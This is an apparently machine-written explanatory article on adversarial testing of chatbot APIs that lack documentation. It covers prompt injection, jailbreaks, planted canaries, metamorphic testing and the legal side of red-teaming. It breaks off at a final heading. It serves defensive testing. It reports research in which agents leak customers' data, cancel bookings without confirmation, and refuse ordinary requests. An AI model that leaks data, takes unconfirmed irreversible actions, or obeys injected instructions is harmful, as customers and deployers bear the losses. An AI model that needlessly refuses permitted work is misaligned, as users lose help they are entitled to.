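# Input validation and adversarial testing of chatbot APIs whose internals are undocumented

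## What a chatbot API is and what an outside tester can see

An API (application programming interface) is an agreed way for one program to send requests to another and get answers back. With a chatbot API, the request is mostly a message in ordinary language and the answer is mostly a written reply. Companies use these APIs to put chatbots on websites, in phone apps and behind support email addresses. The replies come from a large language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of text.

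Anyone with an account, and sometimes anyone at all, can send any message to a chatbot API, so its operators need to know what hostile input can do to it. That depends partly on input validation, the checks a service runs on a message before acting on it. Operators can learn more through adversarial testing, which means sending hostile input on purpose, with permission, to see whether the chatbot leaks data, takes an action it shouldn't or writes something its rules forbid. Testers of ordinary software start from documentation. If order numbers are specified as eight digits long, a tester who sends nine digits knows what should happen. Many chatbots have no such documentation, so the tester has to work out which replies are wrong from the messages and replies alone.

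### One message, from request to reply

A hypothetical bookshop runs a support chatbot that looks up orders, issues refunds and reads the emails that customers send to the shop. Other programs reach the chatbot through a single web address, its endpoint, and the shop has published nothing about how it behaves. The shop rents the model from a provider, the company that runs the model behind its own API. The shop is the deployer, because it builds a chatbot on someone else's model and offers it to the public. The tester's target is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and data.

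A customer writes to a chatbot that a parcel never came and asks for a refund. The service first checks the credential sent with the message, usually a key or a login session. It then checks the message's length and the format of its fields, as any web service would. After that, the text may pass through a guardrail, a filter or classifier outside the model that checks for content the deployer wants to block, such as known attacks.

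The model receives much more text than the customer typed. The shop's software puts a system prompt at the top, which contains the deployer's instructions to the model and is normally hidden from users. The bookshop's might set the tone and rule out refunds on orders older than thirty days. Below that, the software adds the earlier messages of the conversation and any information it has looked up (a step called retrieval), such as the refund policy, the order record and perhaps the customer's last email. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial that uses a refund-handling support agent as its example, calls this assembled text the model context. It distinguishes the model context from the state of the whole system, which also includes the order database, the clock and the support queue.

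The model can output a tool call instead of a reply. A tool call is a short structured request for the surrounding software to do something, such as fetch an order or refund £12. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This can happen several times before the model writes a reply to the customer, and an output guardrail may check that reply before it is sent.

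The provider runs safety systems of its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July 2026, describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer halfway. It also describes real-time scans of certain conversations and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across many conversations. The sequence of filter, model, filter is therefore a simplification, and even the bookshop may not know everything the provider runs.

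| Step | What an outside tester sees |
|---|---|
| Request | Everything, since the tester wrote it |
| Authentication | Whether the service lets the request in |
| Size and format checks | An error, if the service returns one |
| Input guardrail | Nothing directly; perhaps a refusal |
| System prompt and history | The tester's own conversation, but not the instructions |
| Retrieval and tools | Effects only, such as a refund reaching the tester's account |
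| Model | Its text; on some services, token probabilities |
| Output guardrail | Nothing directly; perhaps a reply that breaks off |
| Reply | Everything, including how long it took |

A refusal is hard to trace to its source, because the input guardrail, the model, or something at the provider may have produced it, and the wording may not show which. This matters little when the goal is to judge the chatbot as customers experience it. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, recommends sending test attacks through the system's API rather than straight to the model, so that the test includes the production filters.

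An outside tester's results are hard to compare with a provider's. OpenAI ran the disallowed-content benchmarks in the GPT-5.6 card on the model without its system-level safeguards. A bookshop chatbot built on the same model could do better than those figures because of the added filters, or worse because a careless system prompt and a refund tool give an attacker more to exploit.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

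A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. Prompt injection is input that gets a model to follow instructions its operator did not authorise. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types those instructions into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, they arrive inside a document, a web page or a tool result. In the bookshop's case, a stranger who has never opened the chat window can email the support address, and the text of that email can end up in the same context as the system prompt.

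Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (September 2022), which wrote up examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. The name echoes SQL injection, a much older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025). A database can keep commands and data apart, and developers who use this separation remove the weakness at its root. A language model has no such separation and predicts what comes next from a single run of text. Developers can mark an email as data, train the model to give the system prompt priority or put a detector in front, but each of these adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt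 injection may never be fully mitigated, and that designers should concentrate on limiting what the model can do when an injection succeeds.

More recent evidence doesn't overturn that conclusion, though defences have improved greatly. In June 2026 the OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions.

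Those figures come from OpenAI's own automated attacks. Even at a 0.21% success rate, an attacker can keep trying, because email costs almost nothing to send. If each attempt had that chance independently of the others, which is a crude assumption, the attacker would more likely than not get through within about 330 emails.

Jailbreaks also remain an unsolved problem. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search GPT-5.6 automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned to keep searching for as long as the model was in service.

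### Why the same message can get different replies

An outside tester sees the whole of a reply, but that reply is only one draw from many possible ones. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The sampling temperature, *T*, sets how far the picking strays from the favourite. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

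*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which four tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, each stand for a whole action by the support agent.

| Next action | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

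At a temperature of 1, the denial appears roughly once in fifty tries, so someone who sends the message ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. A small early difference can also grow. If one different token leads to a different tool call that returns different data, the two runs have different contexts from then on.

A log probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities at a temperature of 1. Looking up the order has a log probability of about −0.45, and denying the request has one of about −3.95. If an API returns log probabilities, a tester can see how likely a rare token was without waiting for it to appear.

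At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same message should always get the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study from an AI company, describes sending the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

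The cause is rounding. Computers hold numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that when the two top tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap them.

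Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The new version was slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. Hardware also contributes to the variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports slightly different amounts of instability on two types of graphics processor, and signs that spreading the work over more processors increases it.

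A test result can depend on how many other people are using the provider's service at that moment. Some APIs accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed usually cannot remove the variation caused by other users' traffic when someone else runs the servers. A seed also cannot prevent differences caused by an order record that changed between two runs, or by a model that the provider replaced without notice. For chatbots that can take actions, the OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report how often a finding recurs, since a single pass or fail is weak evidence.

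### Levels of access

Security testers distinguish three levels of access. Black-box testers work only from inputs and visible outputs. Grey-box testers also have some inside knowledge, such as the bookshop's refund rules or the token probabilities. White-box testers have access to source code, instructions, logs or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Testers with more access can also do everything that testers with less access can.

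Papers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts log probabilities as grey-box access, and allows that a black-box evaluator sometimes also gets the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes the chain of thought as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the system prompt, the logs and the records of tool calls but not the model's weights or training data. Someone who is testing the shop's software and treats the model as a bought-in part could fairly call that white-box. A test report is clearer if it lists what the testers had access to.

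Log probabilities are the only grey-box evidence that an outsider can sometimes get just by requesting it from the API. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return them for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The values vary for the batching and hardware reasons already given. When the team sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, each token's log probability fluctuated around an average. These were providers' APIs, however, and a bookshop would have to pass the values on to its own users, which it has little reason to do.

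### Three testers, one chatbot

Throughout their paper, Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the example of a hypothetical financial firm whose assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm, the model's provider and an outside regulator each investigate the same system, but they can collect different evidence, and the regulator's conclusions carry the least confidence. The evidence available to the bookshop's testers would differ in much the same way.

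The provider can inspect the weights, examine the model's internal activity and rerun it with the safeguards off. But it would have difficulty judging whether a particular £12 refund was right, because the rules and order records belong to the shop.

The shop, as deployer, can read the system prompt and the logs, see which tools ran, and replay a conversation with the same retrieved documents. It can also send a bad request directly to the refund function, bypassing the model, to check whether anything there stops it. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends this test on the grounds that a control written only into the system prompt does not hold against injection. But if the model itself behaves oddly, the shop has to probe it from outside like anyone else.

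An independent researcher can see the messages, the replies, their timing and any changes in accounts the researcher controls. Indirect injection is especially hard to test with this access. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, testing it properly may require a dedicated interface that feeds in hostile text by the same route untrusted data would follow. The shop could build such an interface, but the researcher can only email the support address and look for signs in the replies that the injection worked. Charnock and colleagues warn that, in tests on commercially available models, request limits can also keep samples too small for statistics.

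Even when a developer invites outside testers, their access can be limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often get only a black-box API, and that their access depends on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues mention two expert teams that had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A tester can move between these positions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define access by the material an investigator holds, not by job title. If the bookshop gives the researcher its refund rules, the test becomes grey-box, and the researcher can tell a refund that broke the rules from one that only looked generous.

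## Deciding what counts as a failure with and without documentation

A researcher who doesn't know the refund rules can watch the bookshop's chatbot pay out £12 and not know whether it has failed. Testers use the word oracle for whatever tells them if an observed result is right or wrong. A published document is the most convenient oracle, although even careful documents leave some results undecided.

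### Testing against documents

A tester who has documentation can turn each statement in it into at least one test, as with the eight-digit order number, and count any departure from the text as a failure. Coverage is the share of statements tested. If the bookshop had an API reference (the technical description programmers use to connect to a service) with 40 statements, a tester who had covered 30 would have reached 75% coverage and could name the remaining ten.

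The same procedure works for usage policies and for model specifications, which set out how developers want their models to behave, although the statements in these documents are much looser. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applied it to documents from OpenAI (46 statements), Anthropic (49) and Google (23). A language model wrote prompts to test each statement, and the team kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. A second model answered them. A judge model then used the statement and some examples of good and bad answers to mark each reply as adherent or not. With each developer's own model as the judge, Anthropic's models adhered to their developer's document 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

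Ordinary users wouldn't see failures at those rates, because the team chose prompts that would produce a mix of good and bad replies. The scores also depend on how the rules are worded. Under OpenAI's rule on refusals, the model should briefly apologize and briefly say it can't help, which a judge can check easily. Under its rule on imminent harm, the model should try to prevent the harm, but also give a disclaimer and stick to generic advice. Models that explained how to perform CPR in an emergency failed that test because their instructions were too specific. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording, since CPR would have prevented the harm.

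Some statements also conflict with each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts by randomly pairing values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. The team scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

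Models can disagree for many reasons, so Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Three models voted as judges, including OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five under test. The judges faulted all five answers in 0.7% of cases where the five models disagreed little, and in 9.7% of cases where they disagreed a lot. When five very different answers all fail, the likeliest explanation is that the specification leaves no acceptable answer, since such varied answers would otherwise have a better chance of including one. For example, some information has both a research use and a harmful one. Supplying it breaks a safety rule, but refusing breaks the instruction to "assume best intentions".

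Other gaps came from missing detail. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all five models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some added advice on staying safe and some just refused, but the judges passed every answer because the specification gave no grounds for preferring the helpful ones. The judges also read the same text differently. Any two of them agreed on roughly 70% of the replies, and if one judge's objection is enough to fault an answer, the share of faulted answers rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, one judge accepted the reply because it contained nothing false, and another faulted it for leaving out established science.

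These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may score quite differently, but even a better model can't follow two contradictory rules. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on the preferences of language models, the people and algorithms that rank answers during training have to settle such conflicts at their own discretion. A tester who finds such a conflict would do better to report it as a defect in the document than to count it against the chatbot. Even a perfect model specification would not cover the bookshop's refunds.

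### The oracle problem

The difficulty of judging whether a program's output is correct is much older than chatbots. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. It also quotes the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker's description of non-testable programs as those "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". If nobody knows the number a program is meant to compute, a tester can generate as many inputs as they like but can't tell whether the outputs are correct.

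Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects an observed behaviour. Write *D*(*a*) when the oracle accepts behaviour *a*, and *G*(*a*) when *a* really is correct. The oracle is sound if

*D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)

so that everything it accepts is correct, and it is complete if

*G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)

so that it accepts everything correct. An unsound oracle lets faults through. An incomplete one rejects good behaviour. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by a teacher of testing courses, calls these mistakes the miss and the false alarm, and recommends treating every oracle as a fallible aid to a decision. In general no oracle avoids both. An oracle can also be partial, which means that for some behaviours it gives no verdict at all.

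Nearly half of the 694 publications that Barr and colleagues collected concern oracles built from a formal specification, which a researcher outside the bookshop cannot use. Chatbots add further difficulties. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) lists open-ended replies, several valid replies to the same message, sensitivity to context and variation between runs, and notes that even human markers may disagree about what counts as a correct reply.

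The bookshop's case is easier than Weyuker's in one respect, because the shop knows its refund policy and can share it with the tester. Until it does, the tester has to rely on partial oracles, each of which detects some faults and misses others.

### Rules that hold for any service

Some results are wrong whatever the shop's policy. In ordinary software, a crash is nearly always a fault. Barr and colleagues call a check based on such general knowledge an implicit oracle. A chatbot with access to accounts and tools should never reveal another customer's data or take an action the customer hasn't authorised.

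Breaches of both rules can be visible in the chat. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four simulated customer-service agents through conversation alone. When a tester asked the retail agent for a stranger's order and insisted that it was the tester's own, the agent refused, but its refusal included the owner's user ID, city, state and ZIP code. When someone activating a debit card gave the banking agent the wrong card details, it replied with the correct ones, including the security code. The airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, and the customer withdrew the request in the next message, too late to stop the cancellation. Testers can also check arithmetic without documentation. The retail agent told a customer exchanging a $94.01 kettle for a $102.02 one that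 the difference was $7.01, when it was $8.01.

General rules don't catch faults that exist only because of a particular policy. The telecom agent in the same experiment resumed a suspended phone line at the customer's request while a $425 bill was overdue. The company's policy required payment first, but an outsider would see only a customer asking for a service and getting it.

The fault also has to be visible. Lin and colleagues give the example of a tool that silently changes the amount of a refund while the conversation still reads normally. A researcher testing the bookshop could still catch this by checking the payment into their own account. False alarms are also possible. Barr and colleagues warn that behaviour abnormal in one system may be normal in another. For instance, someone who sent a book as a gift may have a good reason to see another person's address.

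### Planted markers

If an unfamiliar name and address appear in a reply, the researcher may not be able to tell whether they belong to a real customer or the model made them up. To remove that doubt, testers plant an invented item, often called a canary, where the chatbot ought to keep it private. They choose an item they would recognise anywhere.

*ContextLeak* (2025), a method for auditing whether a model reveals examples placed in its prompt, uses random strings of characters, rare words and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west". Random strings give the clearest evidence. A case-sensitive string of 16 random letters and digits has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, so a chatbot that produces the right one has almost certainly had access to it. Testing software can search responses for the string automatically, which follows the OWASP AI Exchange's recommendation to pair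 each attack input with a detection method.

What counts as a leak depends on how the test searches for it. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers trained models on fictitious 16-character secrets, then trained them to varying degrees to refuse requests for those secrets. The checking program removes everything except letters and digits before searching for the secret, so added spaces or hyphens make no difference. It also decodes base64, a common way of representing data as plain characters. But it counts only a complete secret with the correct capitalization, so a response containing half the secret would pass.

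*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) reports on Vigil and Rebuff, two tools that add a marker to the system prompt and raise an alarm if it turns up in a reply. With their default settings, neither detected any of the prompt leaks in the experiments. Both tools put the marker in front of the instructions, so a reply can repeat the instructions without the marker. Comparing each reply with the full text of the system prompt avoids that weakness, but it is slower and can only be done by someone who has the system prompt.

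The same limit on access applies to planting markers. The shop can create a fictitious customer with a marker in the address field and test whether anyone else can extract it. An independent researcher has to use accounts they control, for example by putting a marker in the gift message on one account's order and trying to extract it from another account.

A marker in the wrong account's chat is strong evidence of a leak. If no marker appears, the tester knows only that these messages didn't extract it. In the 2026 audit, the researchers knew every secret in advance, so they could measure how much a limited number of queries missed. Someone testing a live service has no such figure for real customers' data.

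### Harmless rewording

Two customers with identical orders should get the same answer about a refund, even if one writes "I'd like my money back" and the other "Please refund me". A tester can check this without knowing the refund policy. The technique is called metamorphic testing, and T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998. The tester states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way, and doesn't need to know the correct output for either input.

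A statement of that kind is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

Here *f* is the system under test, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the inputs, *R*ᵢ is the relation between the inputs, and *R*ₒ is the relation that should hold between the outputs as a result. For a program that squares numbers, if *x*₂ = −*x*₁, the two outputs should be equal. For the bookshop, if *x*₂ is a paraphrase of *x*₁, the two requests should have the same outcome. Some relations require the outcomes to differ. If a request for order details succeeds from the buyer's account, the same request should fail from a stranger's. A tester looking for security faults will want many relations of this kind.

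Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The tasks included answering questions and judging the sentiment of a text. On average, 18% of the tests broke the relation, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80%. In one test, GPT-4 had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. It correctly answered "neutral", but switched to "entailment", meaning that the sentence did follow, when the input was paraphrased.

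The models are old now, but two other results concern the method itself. Of more than 900 violations checked by hand, 62% were judged to be real faults. The false alarms came mostly from rewordings that did not preserve the meaning, as when a simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others came from the program that compared the replies, which sometimes failed to match two different ways of saying that the answer was unknown.

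A more serious problem was that metamorphic testing missed nearly three-quarters of the model's wrong first answers, often because the model made a similar mistake both times. The researchers had the correct answers to the original questions, so they could identify these misses. The first answer was wrong in roughly 37% of the tests, and in 27% of all tests it was wrong but the relation still held. But the method also flagged problems in another 11% of tests, where the first answer was right and checking only the original question would have found nothing.

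When a chatbot can take actions, the tester can avoid much of the trouble of comparing texts by checking the results of those actions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, compares the final state of the system, such as whether a meeting is in the calendar, and ignores the agent's steps and wording. For the bookshop chatbot, the tester would check whether the money was transferred.

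### Five wordings and one refund

Suppose the researcher words the same refund request in five ways, and the chatbot refuses four and pays one. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls these inputs a metamorphic group, and this group violates its relation. Before reporting the violation, the researcher has to rule out two innocent explanations.

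The five refund requests may not have started from the same position. If they all concerned the same order and the chatbot granted the first, it was right to refuse the other four because the shop had already paid. Opening a new chat doesn't undo a refund, so the researcher needs five separate orders with the same price, date and delivery status.

The other explanation is chance. If the chatbot grants a fifth of such requests at random, regardless of wording, five messages will produce exactly one refund 41% of the time. Barr and colleagues note that checking whether single outputs are equal is usually not enough for systems whose output varies between runs, and they describe statistical versions of the technique. The researcher could send each wording ten times, again with matching orders. If the fifth wording gets ten refunds and the other forty messages get none, the wording matters, because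 ten refunds spread at random among fifty messages would all fall on the same wording only about once in two billion tries. If the refunds are scattered across all five wordings, the chatbot is still inconsistent, but rewording isn't the cause.

Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times. Only 28% failed on all ten runs, and 62% failed on six or more. They conclude that instability is not a major concern, which is fair for a survey of hundreds of thousands of tests. It is more worrying for a tester reporting a single violation, since over a third of those tests failed on half of their runs or fewer.

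Once the researcher has repeated the test properly, the result proves that the chatbot treats customers in the same position differently, but not which treatment is right, because the messages and replies could be the same either way. If the shop's limit is 30 days and the orders are 45 days old, the refund was the mistake, and anyone who learns that wording can take money from the shop. If the orders are 12 days old, the four refusals were the mistake, and the shop has a customer-service problem instead of a security one.

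The majority reply may be wrong. The bookshop's five replies all come from one chatbot with one system prompt, so a mistake in that prompt could easily produce four wrong refusals, and could also produce five, in which case the chatbot would pass. Engineers sometimes use majority voting in critical systems, but those votes come from several separately written programs running side by side.

### Comparison with another version or deployment

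For non-testable programs, Davis and Weyuker proposed a pseudo-oracle, a second program that does the same job but was written by different people, perhaps in a different programming language. In this method, called differential testing, the tester gives both programs the same input and investigates when the outputs differ. The bookshop could compare the chatbot on its website with the one that answers its email, or next month's version with this month's.

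Zhang and colleagues did differential testing on a very large scale and found faults as well as gaps in documents. Comparing Claude 4 Opus with Claude 4 Sonnet exposed many needless refusals. In one case, Opus refused to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology, which the team attributes to a classifier guarding the model. In another, larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, an ordinary feature despite the name, while smaller ones treated the request as harmless. The comparison didn't show which model was right in either case, but anyone who knew the subject could tell from the replies.

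Comparing two systems does not reveal faults they share. All of the OpenAI models in that study refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues read the specification as requiring the models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. That reading is open to dispute, but comparing the models' responses could not have flagged the refusal as a possible fault, because they all refused. Similarly, if two shops rent the same model from the same provider, agreement between their chatbots is weaker evidence of correct behavior than agreement between independently built ones.

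Comparing a chatbot with an earlier version assumes that the earlier version was right. When Lin and colleagues' tool explores an agent, it records values the agent states, such as prices, and checks for the same values in later tests. If the agent got a price wrong, the wrong price becomes the expected one. A difference between versions can also be intentional. If the shop extends its refund limit from thirty days to sixty, the new chatbot should approve refunds that the old one refused, and a tester who hasn't heard about the change will report false alarms.

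### A rule agreed with the owner

The simplest way to find out whether a 45-day-old order qualifies for a refund is to ask the shop. A written answer gives the tester an oracle for that rule if the rule is precise enough. "Refund when appropriate" is too vague, but the tester can check "Refund an order once, to the account that placed it, within thirty days of delivery" against the records.

Writing the rule down often shows that nobody has thought it through. Barr and colleagues describe Prowell and Poore's method, in which the analyst lists the possible input sequences and the required response to each. This tends to uncover missing and inconsistent requirements. The bookshop's rule has three yes-or-no conditions (right account, within thirty days, not already refunded), so there are eight cases to ask about. Ten conditions would make 1,024 cases, and the tester would have to concentrate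 on those where a mistake would be serious.

The owner also has to decide how much harm is acceptable. For prompt injection, the OWASP AI Exchange counts a test as failed when the harm is too severe to accept, given how likely the attack is. Its example is a car dealership's chatbot that a user persuades to quote a price. The quotation is a nuisance if it has no legal force, but could be an expensive mistake if the dealership has to honour it. The tester can't tell which from the transcript. The tester and the owner need to settle this before the test, because afterwards the owner would have an incentive to call every finding acceptable.

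Agreed rules can have the same defects as published ones, including contradictions, omissions and wording that would fail good behaviour. They also cover only what somebody thought to ask about. One of Lin and colleagues' tests led the banking agent to close a credit-card account while a replacement card was in the post, which the bank's policy forbade. A tester who had agreed rules on identity checks and confirmation, but hadn't asked about cards in transit, would have marked the agent's behaviour as a pass.

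Without a complete list of rules, the tester cannot calculate coverage. To measure the coverage of their black-box tests, Lin and colleagues had to list 145 behaviours that the agents' policies required. The test-generation tool had no access to this list. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests setting minimum coverage in advance and reporting every untested category of threat as a finding. This gives readers of the test report a list of known omissions, but not a coverage percentage.

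| | Documented behaviour | Undocumented behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The published text, as a person or judge model reads it | General rules, planted markers, consistency between replies or systems, and any rules the owner has agreed |
| Coverage | The share of statements tested | No known total, only a list of what the tester tried and left out |
| Reproducibility | The expected result stays fixed for a given edition of the text, although replies vary | Some expected results come from earlier replies, so a repeat needs the exact messages, the starting state of the accounts, the date and the number of runs |
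| Claim a pass supports | In the cases tried, the chatbot did what the text requires | In the cases tried, the chosen checks found no fault, and the behaviour may still be wrong |

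## Getting permission and agreeing how findings will be reported

A tester who asks the bookshop for its refund rules can ask for written permission in the same conversation. The shop can agree to tests of its own software, accounts and refund tool, but it can't waive the terms of the provider it rents the model from. The tester's hostile messages reach that provider under the shop's account, so the provider may mistake them for misuse and suspend the account. The shop's customers would then lose the chatbot too.

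The provider's consent is also incomplete, because the provider has no authority over the shop's order records. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes systems that third parties own or run, and refers researchers to those parties' own rules. Under its bounty for safety flaws, OpenAI (2026) similarly requires anyone testing certain connections between a model and outside tools to obey the terms of any third parties involved. The tester therefore needs written authorisation from both the shop and the provider, stating which systems, dates, people and kinds of attack it covers. If the provider's published policy plainly allows the test, a dated copy may serve as the provider's authorisation.

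### Rules for the test

The shop should create customers, orders and email addresses for the test, so that no real person's data is at risk and staff can recognise the traffic. Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, similarly requires testers to register with a dedicated email address and put their username in their requests.

The refund tool should use a copy of the payment system that records refunds without sending money. The shop can also reset the copy after each test instead of creating dozens of matching orders. The copy may lack a check that the live system has, such as a bank's fraud screening, so the tester should note which system produced each result.

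Running 500 six-message test conversations ten times each takes 30,000 requests. At one request per second, that takes more than eight hours, and someone has to pay for the model's output. The shop and the tester should agree on a spending cap and a maximum request rate, and check both against the provider's limits. Anthropic's disclosure policy forbids tools that generate substantial traffic.

They also need to agree when to stop, such as when a refund turns out to be real or a reply contains a real customer's data. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that researchers who expose other people's data stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy. Under Anthropic's policy, researchers should also exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists.

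Those rules conflict with the need for repeated tries and complete records, because a researcher who stops after one leak can't measure how often leaks happen, and deleting the reply destroys the evidence. Planted markers solve much of the problem, since the tester can extract an invented customer's address fifty times without harming anyone. For a real leak, the shop can preserve the record from its own logs if the researcher gives it the exact time.

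### The law for uninvited researchers

Researchers often test chatbots without an invitation, and the first obstacle is the terms of service they accepted when they opened an account. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies in 2024. They found that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around safety rules, with no clear exception for research. Companies can enforce these terms by closing accounts or suing. The team knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

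Computer misuse law is a separate risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and many violations are also crimes. Longpre and colleagues note that applying the Act to adversarial attacks on AI models is complicated. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss The New York Times's copyright suit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

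The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which fits a leaked address better than a chatbot that writes hate speech. The policy doesn't help researchers abroad either. If the bookshop is British, the relevant law is more likely to be the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access an offence.

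Researchers have also worried about Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A safety filter might conceivably count as such a measure. The government considers exemptions every three years. In October 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended against one for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, and the Librarian of Congress accepted the recommendation.

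The Office reasoned that researchers' difficulties come from companies' control over their online platforms. An exemption from section 1201 would not stop a company from closing an account. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises on these exemptions, had supported the request. It thought section 1201 wouldn't cover most of the research but could cover certain prompts, and it believed researchers who described a chilling effect.

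The decision did not make AI research illegal or settle whether a jailbreak can breach section 1201. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption* (2024), the Office's Suzy Wilson explains that the denial is not a judgment on the policy behind the research: "it simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Librarian urged Congress to take up the subject.

### What companies currently promise

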